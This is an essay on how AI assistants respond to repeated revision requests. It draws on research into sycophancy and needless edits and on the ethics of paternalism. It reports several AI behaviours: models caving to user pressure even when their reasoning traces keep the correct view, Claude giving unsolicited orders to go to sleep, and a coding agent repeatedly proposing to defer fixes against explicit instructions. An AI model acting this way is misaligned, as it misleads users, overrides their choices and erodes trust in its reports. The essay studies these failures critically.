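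Only one of the quoted posts is about help with a text. The poster gets anxious about emailing their supervisor and says ChatGPT helps them phrase the emails well. Barkhuff counts this as using AI to make decisions. It might be, but the quotation doesn't mention repeated requests or recurring doubt, and many people without OCD would say the same. An assistant would probably be wrong to treat this message as a symptom.

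The International OCD Foundation published Karr's advice on its blog as signed commentary, not as a formal position. Karr lists chatbots among "digital reassurance traps", along with medical websites and location-tracking apps, and warns that chatbots will keep reassuring users when a skilled therapist would see that more reassurance was harmful. The Reddit post about ChatGPT's refusal suggests that this doesn't happen in every conversation. Karr also cites a study suggesting that people look for reassurance online when they feel ashamed or fear being judged, and turn to other people when they want emotional support.

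Neither Barkhuff nor Karr measured how chatbots affect users' symptoms. That would require following people with OCD for weeks or months and comparing those whose assistant answered every repeated question with those whose assistant responded differently. Barkhuff proposed that chatbots decline to answer questions that users ask repeatedly, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours, but did not test either idea. Declining to answer could make users angry and lead them to look for another source, the same reactions people described when relatives refused. A setting that users had to turn on would also miss many of the people it was meant for, because up to 75% of OCD cases in the United States are undetected or undiagnosed, according to a report Barkhuff cites.

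## Sycophancy and the habit of always making a change

An assistant that revises an applicant's letter for the twentieth time may only be doing its job. Whether it is also being sycophantic, pleasing the applicant at the expense of accuracy or the applicant's interests, depends mostly on what it says about the new draft.

Researchers have usually measured sycophancy as agreement, by checking whether a model endorses a user's false claim or drops a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model replies "You did what's right for you", it flatters the user while disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer,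 Duong and colleagues, 2026) treats excessive praise as a separate type, because a model can praise someone lavishly while disagreeing with them, or agree without any praise.

### Four things a reply can do

On the twentieth revision request, an assistant may do what the applicant asked, praise the new version without good reason, agree that the old version was faulty when it was not, or change something only because the applicant asked for a change. One reply can do all four, but they are not equally bad.

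Making a change the applicant asked for is ordinary help, since it is their letter and they may prefer a version that the assistant considers no better. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, includes a rule against overriding users' choices. An assistant that refused to revise the letter again until the applicant agreed to send it would break this rule. The assistant should still point out anything important that a change removes. Under another *FIGS* rule, a model fails if it opens with "the draft looks good" and buries a serious objection among minor edits.

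Praise without grounds is sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues measure it by comparing the praise in a reply with the praise that the situation warrants:

X = max(0, P − W),

where P is the intensity of the praise and W is the amount warranted by the quality of the user's contribution and the ability one would expect of that user. A child who adds five and five correctly deserves more praise than a mathematics professor who does the same. To take invented numbers, two compliments with intensities of 0.8 and 0.6 give P = 1.4. If the work warranted 0.5, the excess is 0.9.

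By this measure, 12% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash praised the user too much. The rate depended heavily on the subject; Claude's was 0.3% in chemistry and 42% in moral reasoning. Judging a cover letter is probably more like moral reasoning, since there is no answer key to show that the praise was undeserved. But the study covered praise for what users had written themselves. An assistant that calls its twentieth draft "much stronger" is praising its own work, and these figures don't measure how often that happens.

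Agreeing that the text has a fault that isn't there is also sycophancy, because "You're right, the opening was weak" is a claim about the old draft. If the opening was fine, the applicant in version B may throw away a good sentence. In version C, apologising for a phrase that "could have sounded disloyal" confirms the fear behind the request. The assistant should still change its assessment if it has a new reason. If the applicant explains that the letter's reader used to run the organisation they have just left, a previously harmless joke about that organisation may now be a fault.

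An apology alone doesn't show that a model has changed its position. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when users disagree with them. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those maintained the original claim. "Sorry, I can see this is frustrating, but I still think the opening works" is an honest reply.

Changing something because the applicant asked for a change is the hardest of the four to classify. If they ask for a different opening, writing one is helpful. If they ask the assistant to fix whatever is still wrong and nothing is, making an edit falsely implies that the assistant found a fault. A request to "make it better" falls somewhere between these. The assistant can reasonably offer a variation in response, as long as it doesn't present the variation as a correction.

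### Does style have a correct answer?

One objection is that an assistant can't be sycophantic about style, because style has no correct answer. If the assistant first prefers the fourth draft and then agrees that the twentieth reads better, perhaps it has only changed its mind about a matter of taste.

People do disagree about such judgments. For *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) had people read short stories with feedback from language models and say whether they agreed when the feedback called a story perfect. The readers' answers matched one another's only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a score of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Even when judging excessive praise, two experienced teachers agreed only moderately about which replies in Vennemeyer and colleagues' study went too far.

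But the objection applies to less of a letter than it seems to. An assistant can be plainly wrong about whether a draft is shorter, repeats itself or still mentions the night shelter. Even on matters of pure taste, it can be sycophantic if its opinion just follows the user's.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tests for sycophancy by presenting a model with each side of a question in a separate conversation. The model agreed with one side of the cats-or-dogs question in 100% of trials and with the other in 95%. The results for tea and coffee were the same. On books and films, it agreed with one side in 90% of trials and with the other in only 16%, so it did not agree with everything.

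The same test works for a letter. Someone could paste both the fourth and twentieth drafts into each of two new chats, claim to prefer the fourth in one and the twentieth in the other, and ask for an opinion. If the assistant agrees both times, its agreement doesn't show which draft is better.

*BASIL* (2025) points out that a model that moves towards the user's opinion may be updating rationally, because the user's message may contain evidence. The applicant's dislike of a sentence is good evidence that it doesn't sound like them, but much weaker evidence that the charity will dislike it.

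### How easily models give way

Even a challenge that gives no reason to reconsider can change a model's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten models reversed an average of 46% of their classifications when asked "are you sure?" *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) found much lower rates when six older models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Asking them to reconsider changed 4% to 11% of their answers, and telling them they were wrong changed 15% to 34%. These rates depend partly on the test format, so they are only a rough guide to what a model will do in an ordinary chat.

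Models also change their assessments of written work. In one experiment in *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI referee criticised research papers and then received a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. It raised the scores of 81% of the papers and lowered none.

The applicant in version B pushes in the opposite direction by treating every draft as inadequate. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test. The researchers asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes adding a note that the text was a revision and had received a low score before. They had picked that score at random, and the texts never changed. The note still lowered the average score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.71 points and from GPT-4.1 by 0.41, though scores from two of the Llama models barely changed. For creative writing,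 the average drop across models was 0.28 points.

This experiment had no user to please, so the drop is better described as anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later judgment. Nineteen complaints in a conversation might affect an assistant in a similar way. The assistant could then accept an imaginary fault without any tendency to flatter, but the applicant would get the same bad advice.

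*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models under pressure for much longer. It started from 100 questions that assumed something false and 100 that assumed a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who firmly believed the assumption and never conceded. In each turn, the simulated user read the latest reply, chose from 24 tactics and wrote a one-sentence challenge with a new argument. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the model collapsed, which meant stating the false claim or stereotype in its own voice as a general truth. A vague concession did not count.

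In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the lights detect metal electromagnetically, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user. Its reasoning trace, the text that some models produce before a reply, described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply contained no such note.

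The four commercial models collapsed at these rates:

| Model | Assumption in the question | By turn 5 | By turn 20 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | False fact | 51% | 97% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | False fact | 50% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | False fact | 42% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | False fact | 25% | 58% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stereotype | 41% | 60% | 62% |
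| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Stereotype | 30% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stereotype | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Stereotype | 0% | 18% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions, depending on the model, that the model never answered correctly in the first place. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own. A person checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.

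A test that stopped after five turns would have missed many of these failures. But turn 20 was not a special threshold. Gemini had already collapsed on 93% of the false facts by turn 10, and no model's collapse rate rose by more than seven percentage points between turns 20 and 25.

Tang and colleagues then looked at the reasoning traces from the turns in which models collapsed. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the trace still contained the correct position in 83% to 87% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, it did in 50% of cases involving false facts and 65% of those involving stereotypes. GPT-5.6 Terra's traces were not available. The researchers conclude that the models choose to please the user. The traces suggest that most collapses weren't due to ignorance, but they can't establish a motive, since a trace may omit something that influenced the reply.

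Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The model's position weakened in 44% of the turns that used one, compared with 22% for direct pushback and 20% for faulty logic. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, it gives some reason to worry that in version C, a frightened applicant may talk the assistant out of a correct assessment more easily than a calm one would.

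*SPINE* tests facts and stereotypes, not judgments of prose. Its simulated user is always wrong and argues in every turn, whereas the applicant in version B may be right and mostly asks for another draft. We therefore can't use the collapse rates to estimate how often an assistant will wrongly agree that a letter needs more work. But they do show that after twenty rounds of disagreement, an assistant's opinion may reflect the disagreement more than the evidence.

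### Why users may not notice or mind

Cheng and colleagues found that users tend to prefer sycophancy, even when it affects their judgment. This preference makes sycophancy harder to correct. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did when responding to the same requests for advice. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's community, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

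Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which most people would blame them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic model and the others to one that did not endorse their behaviour.

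The sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined ones. They also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live conversations and by 21% and 28% in the imagined ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

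Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies as 9% to 15% better in quality. They also trusted the model more, and some described it as objective or fair. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, participants were 13% more willing to use it again. So if an applicant is pleased to hear "this version is much stronger," that is poor evidence that the assistant was right.

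These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't distinguish a liking for flattery from a dislike of criticism. They also concerned personal conflicts, which people may take more personally than a comment on a paragraph.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied a task closer to editing. In one of their two studies, 198 people each wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from GPT-5.4 mini at least twice on each email and then revised it themselves. The researchers assigned each person an objective assistant, a mildly or strongly sycophantic one, or the model without special instructions.

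Across the two studies, people found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic assistants above the ordinary one. The ordinary assistant was already quite sycophantic, so extra flattery may have added little. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between the groups. An applicant might therefore like an honest editor less and still not write a better letter, at least after only a few rounds.

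Some of that dislike may be avoidable. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) took replies to people seeking advice and rewrote them to engage more with the asker's view without changing the conclusion. Participants rated the rewritten versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and preferred them even when they thought the asker was in the wrong. Rewriting replies that a model had written raised ratings by only 0.13 points.

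Telling a model only to be accurate can make it colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with five user messages each. Under an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios, which the researchers had selected to be difficult. Telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first reduced its rate from 64% to 7%. But in a separate set of scenarios, the model then ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings or circumstances in 42% of conversations, up from 5%. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, cut sycophancy to 25% without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

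### Needless edits

An assistant may also make unnecessary changes even when flattery isn't involved. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) call this tendency action bias. They gave 200 reports of already fixed bugs to coding agents, which are models that edit software with little supervision. The right response was to leave the program alone, apart from any changes to tests or documentation. Five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

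The wording of the instructions made a large difference for the two models that the researchers studied more closely:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the program alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the program alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the program to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

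Checking for the bug did not help much by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone in 80% and 81% of cases under the last two instructions, but it was much more likely to leave the program alone when the instruction explicitly allowed this. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect.

Permission to change nothing also made the models more likely to miss necessary fixes. In another 150 cases, the program contained a faulty repair that still needed fixing. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the program alone 71% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 77%. When the instruction allowed them to change nothing, these rates rose to 81% and 94%. An assistant that is allowed to call a letter finished may likewise do so too early.

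Gloaguen and colleagues suggest the name "task-level sycophancy" for accepting the premise of a bug report without questioning it. The comparison with sycophancy is useful, but a habit of editing needn't involve an attempt to please. The researchers themselves attribute the behavior to training mostly on tasks in which something needs to change. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models rewrite far more of a nearly correct program than its one fault requires. The models behave as if the task were to deliver robust code, and explicitly telling them to preserve the original helps.

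The nearest equivalent on prose is probably Rashkin and colleagues' test of writing feedback. They took 326 short stories and made three damaged copies of each, by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences or translating the story back and forth ten times. Eight models then gave feedback, with instructions to write "The text is perfect as-is" if they found no problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro approved only 7% of the texts, and just over half of those were undamaged, which implies that it approved only about 15% of the undamaged stories. GPT-3.5 approved 43% of the texts, but only 29% of those were undamaged, close to the 25% expected from guessing. So telling a model that it may approve a text does not make it good at judging when to do so. These models are old, however, and an undamaged story may still have room for improvement.

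Corrections to professional Chinese writing offer more direct evidence. In *CLFEC* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 edits per 100 characters in error-free text, more than the 0.72 in the reference corrections for text with both language and factual errors. Running the model as an agent reduced its edits to error-free text to 0.39. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes the same problem in grammar correction, where models alter correct sentences to make them more fluent. To reduce this, the paper proposes having a model correct the text several times and choosing which edits to keep by majority vote.

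Models don't always edit too much. *LangMark* (2025) tested them on correcting machine translations, and even the models that made the most edits changed less than professional linguists did. When Wu and colleagues allowed GPT-5.5 to keep sentences that were already good, it returned nearly all their conference abstracts unchanged at least once. The applicant in version B could give the assistant a similar choice by writing "Make it better, or tell me if it's ready."

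### "Better now?"

Suppose the applicant in version B reads the twentieth draft and asks, "better now?" The draft is 40 words longer than the fourth. It opens with a general sentence about the housing crisis, and the applicant's year at the night shelter has moved from the first line to the third paragraph.

A sycophantic assistant might reply, "Yes, much better! You were right that the old opening fell flat. This one really shines, and I've polished the ending too." The assistant doesn't say what improved. It also credits the applicant with saying that the opening fell flat, when they had written only "still not right". The change to the ending was needless, because the applicant had asked a question, not requested a revision. They now have a twenty-first draft to check, and some reason to think a twenty-second might be better.

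An honest assistant might reply, "Not really. It's 40 words longer than the fourth draft, and your year at the night shelter no longer comes first. I'd send the fourth. If a particular sentence bothers you, I can work on it." Preferring the fourth draft is a judgment, but the applicant can check both facts behind it and may still choose the twentieth. The assistant also admits that its latest revision didn't help, without mentioning how often the applicant has asked.

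The honest answer can also be yes. If the latest draft had corrected the charity's name, as in version A, refusing to call that an improvement just to seem independent would be as inaccurate as the flattery. One simple check is to imagine the applicant had written "worse now?" instead. The sycophantic assistant would probably apologise and start another draft, while the honest one would reach the same conclusion from the same comparison.

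## Commenting on a user's behaviour without being asked

When the applicant in version B asks "better now?", the assistant can give an honest answer by comparing two drafts. In version C, nobody has asked it whether all this softening is a good idea. If it writes "You've asked about that line six times, and applications close at five", it is commenting on the applicant's behaviour without an invitation. The argument for doing so has four premises:

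1. The repeated requests are harming the applicant.
2. The assistant can recognise this.
3. A comment would help.
4. Making the comment is part of the assistant's role.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true in a given conversation, independently of the others, all four would be true only 41% of the time. They aren't independent, because an assistant that has understood the problem is more likely to say something useful about it. Still, someone can find every premise plausible and be wrong to speak up. Whether to speak up also depends heavily on the comment, because reminding the applicant of the deadline requires assuming much less than remarking that they seem anxious.

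### Harm in the applicant's own terms

By the twentieth request in version C, the applicant may be about to miss the deadline, and softening the text may have removed its plainest sentence about the night shelter. The assistant's answers may also be prolonging the applicant's doubt, although the evidence that reassurance does this is fairly weak.

One objection is that the applicant is entitled to decide how to spend the afternoon. Many people would spend one on a letter for a job they badly want, and an assistant that calls this harmful is imposing its own idea of how much care a letter deserves. The applicant may well send the letter at the end of the afternoon and think no more about it.

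This objection is right in many conversations. If there is no deadline and the drafts aren't getting worse, the assistant has little basis for calling the requests harmful. In version C, though, it can describe the harm in the applicant's own terms, because they want the job, they mentioned the closing time themselves, and the charity won't read a letter that arrives at six.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells them to minimise side effects and notes that even generating text may use up the user's time and money. This only weakly supports commenting, since a user who asks for a draft has presumably accepted spending both.

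### What the assistant can recognise

The second premise is easier to attack, because the assistant knows so little about the user. The same twenty messages could come from someone with OCD, someone whose cautious aunt is reading along, or someone who once caused an argument at this charity.

Companies train models to notice when a user is struggling. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a ChatGPT update that reduced responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. But that work concerned mental and emotional distress, and a polite request to soften a sentence may show no sign of it, so a model that handles distress very well could still misread the applicant.

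The best reply to this objection is for the assistant to claim less. It knows that the applicant has asked about the same line six times and that its own answer has not changed, but it doesn't know why they keep asking. Under OpenAI's current Model Spec, models should similarly distinguish what a user has said from what the models have inferred, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. The assistant can say "I've looked at that line again and still can't find anything disloyal in it" without going beyond what it knows. "You seem anxious" is a guess, and it will usually be wrong if few people who revise a lot are anxious.

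### When Claude told users to go to sleep

In 2026, Claude was interrupting long conversations to tell users to go to bed, and it guessed wrong about many of them. A news article reposted on longform.social dates the habit to at least March. By mid-May, hundreds of people had described it on Reddit, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) in *Fortune*.

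Claude told some users simply to "get some rest" and sent others longer, more personal messages. It often repeated itself, telling one person, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Thairath Online's *Claude AI Goes Viral for Telling Users to Stop Working* (2026) reports that Claude also reminded people to drink water.

Some users found the messages "thoughtful". Others were annoyed, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. One wrote that it would send them to bed "at like 8:30 in the morning" and suggest continuing in the morning. Claude had the time right with another user, who was coding late at night, but they still complained of "unsolicited bedtime enforcement" when it tried to end the session and said the work would be better after some sleep.

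Sam McAllister, a member of Anthropic's staff, called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" in a post on X. McAllister wrote that the company knew about it and hoped to fix it in future models, but did not explain the cause.

Other people suggested that Anthropic had added the messages on purpose to protect users' wellbeing, which is hard to reconcile with McAllister's description of them as something to fix. Another suggestion was that Anthropic wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both explanations unlikely because Claude isn't told how much someone has used it, and points out that Anthropic had just arranged to get much more computing capacity.

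Jan Liphardt, a professor of bioengineering at Stanford, thought Claude was repeating what people write in similar situations, because it was trained on thousands of books that describe humans needing sleep. Leo Derikiants, who co-founded a small AI laboratory, suggested that the cause might instead be a hidden instruction in the system prompt, or that a model might start using phrases like "good night" when a conversation nearly fills the amount of text it can process at once.

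Thairath Online linked the habit to Anthropic's emphasis on safety and ethics. That emphasis could plausibly have produced the habit through training. Anthropic's *protecting well being of users* says the company rewards Claude during training for responding appropriately in sensitive conversations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, warns that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Its example is a rule always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, which might teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Similarly, a model trained to look after distressed users might end up telling programmers to go to bed, but nobody has shown that this happened.

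Several of these explanations could be true together. Claude has no clock, and people who have been talking to it for a long time are often close to bedtime. This would account for the mistakes in the morning, because a long conversation looks much the same to the model at any hour. Anthropic could test the idea by running identical long conversations with different times in the prompt, but it doesn't appear to have published such a test.

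It is also unclear whether later models fixed the problem. *Claude Is Still Telling Users to Go to Bed* reports that complaints continued after Anthropic indicated it was working on a fix, and that people who use Claude as a work tool found the advice condescending. The complaints show that the behaviour continued for a while, but not how common it remained. Anthropic has released several models since May and does not seem to have announced a fix.

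Claude's advice depended on two things it couldn't see, the time of day and how tired the user was. An assistant in version C could easily make the same mistake by telling the applicant at two o'clock that time is running out. It could instead say "You mentioned that applications close at five", which is true at any hour and lets the applicant work out how much time is left.

### Would a comment help?

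Even an accurate comment can fail, because an applicant who is ashamed of asking so often may decide that even the assistant has had enough of them. Someone else might take the comment as reassurance and soon return with a new doubt. People with OCD or health anxiety mostly kept asking when others withheld reassurance. No published trial seems to have tested such a comment from an AI assistant.

Some comments, however, help because they give the user useful information. An applicant who has lost track of time only needs to be reminded of the deadline, whether or not they are anxious. If they already knew, they have read one unnecessary sentence and still have their new draft. Pointing out that the softening has removed something important helps in the same way. There is much less reason to expect that telling the applicant how often they have asked will change anything. Any comment becomes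 a nuisance by the third time the assistant makes it.

Break reminders are probably the most widely used form of unrequested comment. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a reminder during long sessions, asking whether it is a good time for a break. Users can dismiss it with a click. The reminder depends on the length of the session, not on a model's impression of the user, so nobody need feel judged by it. For the same reason, the applicant in version A could see it just as easily as the one in version C.

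OpenAI does not appear to have published any data on whether the reminders lead people to take breaks, or whether those who do are glad they did. The company could test this by showing the reminders to a random half of users and asking both halves the next day how they felt about the time they had spent. Without a test like this, there is no good evidence that the reminders help people.

### An assistant in a hurry

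An assistant may also urge someone to finish for reasons that have nothing to do with that person's interests. The technology publisher O'Reilly published a software developer's account of using Claude Cowork to plan and supervise work on an open-source bug-finding tool. The developer had told it that there was no deadline and that every outstanding fix would go into the current release, but it kept proposing to ship the release and leave some fixes for a next version that nobody had planned.

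In one message, the agent listed fixes it considered "acceptable to defer" and also quoted the developer's instruction not to defer anything. When the developer had Cowork search about six weeks of chats, it found more than a dozen similar proposals, five of which directly contradicted an instruction still in the conversation. A second agent, with a separate memory, made the same kind of proposal.

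The developer asked the model to explain its behaviour. It replied that it had felt pressure to deliver quickly and that "the pressure was self-imposed". The developer treated this as a guess, because models often explain their behaviour without mentioning what influenced it. A model in a fresh chat then read the transcript and noticed that nearly every reply ended by proposing another action for the developer to approve, so the developer could stop only by turning something down. The developer calls this "continuation pressure". Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher who read a draft of the account, thought instead that the model was trying to resolve every open item but not to end the conversation.

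The developer first required a safety pause in scripts that perform destructive operations, but this did not change the wider habit. The developer then banned closing offers such as "want me to", but replaced the ban within a day, expecting the model to reword them. Under the next rule, the model had to end each reply when the work was done, without proposing or announcing a next step. The old pattern did not return over hundreds of turns, although the developer doubts that the underlying pressure has gone.

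This is one person's experience with software, and Cowork itself compiled the list of incidents. Even so, it gives two reasons for caution about a cover letter. The assistant may say "It's ready, send it" out of a habit of wrapping things up, in which case the remark is no better evidence of the letter's quality than "much stronger" would be. And if each of nineteen revisions ended with "Would you like me to polish it further?", the assistant has been inviting the behaviour it is considering commenting on.

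Before the assistant says anything about the applicant, it should drop the line offering more help. Leaving it out embarrasses nobody and doesn't require guessing why the applicant keeps asking. If the assistant still wants to offer help, it can ask which sentence bothers them, a question that is harder to answer out of habit.

### Is it the assistant's business?

The applicant asked the assistant only to edit, and might reasonably feel that their habits are none of its business. Philosophers would describe this as a worry about paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice, without their consent, for their own good.

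Gerald Dworkin's entry "Paternalism" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* defines an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will make them better off or protect their interests. A comment usually doesn't meet the first condition. An applicant who reads "applications close at five" can still ask for another draft, and knows more than before.

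John Stuart Mill strongly opposed paternalism but had no objection to comments. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do anything, but that others may offer advice, and even press it on them, as long as that person makes the final decision. He gave the example of an official who sees someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, the official may pull the person back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, the official should only warn them. Mill made exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from thinking properly.

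Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986), where he accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice is substantially involuntary, perhaps because the person is mistaken about the facts or not in control of themselves, or when a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism protects competent adults from choices they have made freely and with full knowledge.

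On this scale, a comment in version C is normally not paternalistic at all, but it could become so if the assistant used it to manipulate the applicant. For example, the assistant might believe the letter had a small fault but call it perfect so that the applicant would send it in time. The applicant would then be deciding based on something the assistant had made up for their benefit.

The assistant might also delay returning the draft until the applicant has answered the question "Do you know that applications close at five?" This is soft paternalism, since it is meant to check that the applicant is making an informed choice. But the delay uses up some of the time it is meant to protect. The assistant could return the draft and ask the question in the same message, which would make the same check without the delay.

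Refusing a twentieth revision is hard paternalism if the applicant knows the time, understands what the text has lost through softening and still wants another draft. The refusal is less serious because the applicant can edit the sentence by hand or open another chat. But Dworkin's definition still covers it, since it includes omissions, and the assistant would be withholding ordinary help because it thinks it knows better. It could defend the refusal as soft paternalism only if the requests were compulsive enough to be involuntary. Mill's "absorption" might describe some applicants at that point. However, being anxious doesn't make someone incapable of choosing, and an assistant that has only the conversation to go on can rarely tell whether an anxious applicant's requests are involuntary.

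Dworkin also distinguishes between interfering with the means people choose and interfering with their goals. The applicant wants the job, and another hour of softening the text is a poor way to get it. If the assistant mentions this, it accepts their goal. Telling them to care less about what strangers think would be an attempt to change the goal. That advice may be right, but it goes well beyond the editing they asked for.

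So the fourth premise holds for only some comments. An editor who knew the closing time would mention it, and most clients would be grateful, but the editor would need to know a client quite well before bringing up the client's anxiety.

### What Anthropic's constitution says

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider what users want right now, what they ultimately want, which standards they would take for granted, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their wellbeing. These considerations conflict in version C, where the applicant wants a softer sentence now but ultimately wants a job.

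The constitution has a fairly close example, in which a user tells Claude that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, and Claude "might notice this stress and consider whether to address it". This leaves open whether Claude should mention the stress, and how. A more useful example is that when someone asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out any others it notices but need not fix them. By the same reasoning, Claude could soften the sentence the applicant named and mention that an earlier change removed the year at the night shelter.

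Claude should judge a user's reliance on it by whether the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. A poet who wants twenty versions of a line presumably would, while an applicant who missed a deadline to get a twenty-first draft presumably would not. But Claude has to predict the applicant's view while the applicant is telling it the opposite.

The constitution also says that people often see "enabling unhealthy patterns" as corrosive, and various forms of paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. In version C, silent compliance might be an instance of the first and a comment an instance of the second. Askell and colleagues deliberately give no rule for deciding, because they generally prefer developing good judgment in Claude to giving it strict rules. They accept that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable.

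Claude's constitution is clearer about refusing. It says Claude should treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them" and that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. It would be odd to be stricter about revising a cover letter.

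A business that builds a service on Claude can narrow these defaults. According to the constitution, Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics with users, because the instruction plausibly has a legitimate purpose and little potential for harm. On a recruitment site with such an instruction, Claude could still mention the closing time, but it should probably not comment on the applicant's worries.

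### What OpenAI's Model Spec says

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected.

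The passage closest to version C, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is about an angry email that a user might later regret sending. The model can raise this possibility "when appropriate" and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately works out what someone "really" wants risks paternalism or worse.

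Under these rules, the assistant may remind the applicant about five o'clock. It may not withhold the next draft because it thinks a calmer applicant would have sent the letter by now. OpenAI had already given its general reason for such restraint when it explained its approach to the Spec. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

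The email is a simpler case in that there is an obvious moment for a warning, just before the user clicks send, which they can't undo. In version C, the danger is that the user never sends anything, and each request is harmless by itself. "When appropriate" is too vague to settle whether the right moment is the fourth request or the twentieth.

Other parts of the new Spec limit what the assistant should bring up. KIberblick reports that a model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". The number of earlier requests is always available, so the assistant needs a better reason to mention it, such as having given the same answer each time. If the applicant asks why it brought the subject up, it should explain fully and accurately. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the assistant should also not tell people what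 it thinks they want to hear. It should therefore not praise the softer letter to keep the applicant happy.

The 2025 version was blunter about the limits. It said models could politely push back when a request ran against the user's interests, but should respect the user's final decision and never refuse a request unless a higher-ranking instruction required it. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and considers the new one similar in philosophy and practice, so refusing to revise a harmless letter would still be hard to justify.

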